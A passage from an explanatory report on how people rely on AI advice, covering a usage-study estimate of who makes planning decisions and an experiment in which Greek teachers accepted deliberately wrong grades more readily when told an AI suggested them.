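In the usage study, Anthropic estimates that users make about 70% of the planning decisions in a typical session, such as what to do and which approach to take, while Claude makes about 80% of the decisions about how to carry them out. Choosing a measure of productivity is a planning decision, and the analysts in the trial had the final say on every such choice, but the coin flips determined most of them. A transcript in which the user approves a plan may therefore overstate how much of the plan came from the user.

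### Teachers correcting a wrong grade

Unlike the analyst trial, an experiment with teachers included a right answer and a human adviser. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos gave more than 1,300 teachers in Greece a piece of student work in their own subject, as Dolan (2026) describes in *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes*. Each piece came with a suggested grade of 5 out of 10 and a checklist of what the student had got right and wrong.

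The suggested grade was always wrong. Some teachers saw work that deserved an 8, so the grade was too harsh, and others saw work that deserved a 2, so it was too lenient. The researchers told teachers, at random, that the grade came from either an AI system or a human colleague. They then measured how far each teacher's final grade was from the correct one.

When the suggested grade was too harsh, teachers' remaining error was 22% larger if they thought the suggestion came from an AI rather than a colleague. For instance, if they ended up one point below the correct grade after a colleague's suggestion, they would end up 1.22 points below it after an AI's. When the suggested grade was too lenient, whether they thought it came from an AI or a colleague made no statistically significant difference.

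The teachers knew their subjects and had the checklist in front of them, so a lack of domain skill is a poor explanation for the extra error. Random assignment should have made the groups about equally capable, and only the label differed. A general tendency to defer to machines does not fit the result either, because it should have appeared with lenient grades too. The teachers seem to have treated harshness as a sign that the AI was rigorous. Their ratings of its ability and responsibility accounted for more than half of the effect. When the AI graded leniently, they thought less of it and overruled it.

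Most of these teachers said they did not want to use AI for grading, and they rated it as less fair and less competent than a colleague. As in the investment games, people's stated views of AI poorly predicted how they used its advice. The experiment isolates the effect of the AI label, but because no group graded the work without a suggestion, it cannot show how much of the remaining error came from the suggested grade rather than the teachers' own standards.

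The effect was strongest among younger, more educated and more technologically confident teachers. This counts against the idea that familiarity with technology protects people from overreliance, although people can be confident with technology without knowing how AI systems fail. Younger teachers may have deferred more because they usually have less grading experience, as the skill explanation predicts, or because they have a higher opinion of machines.
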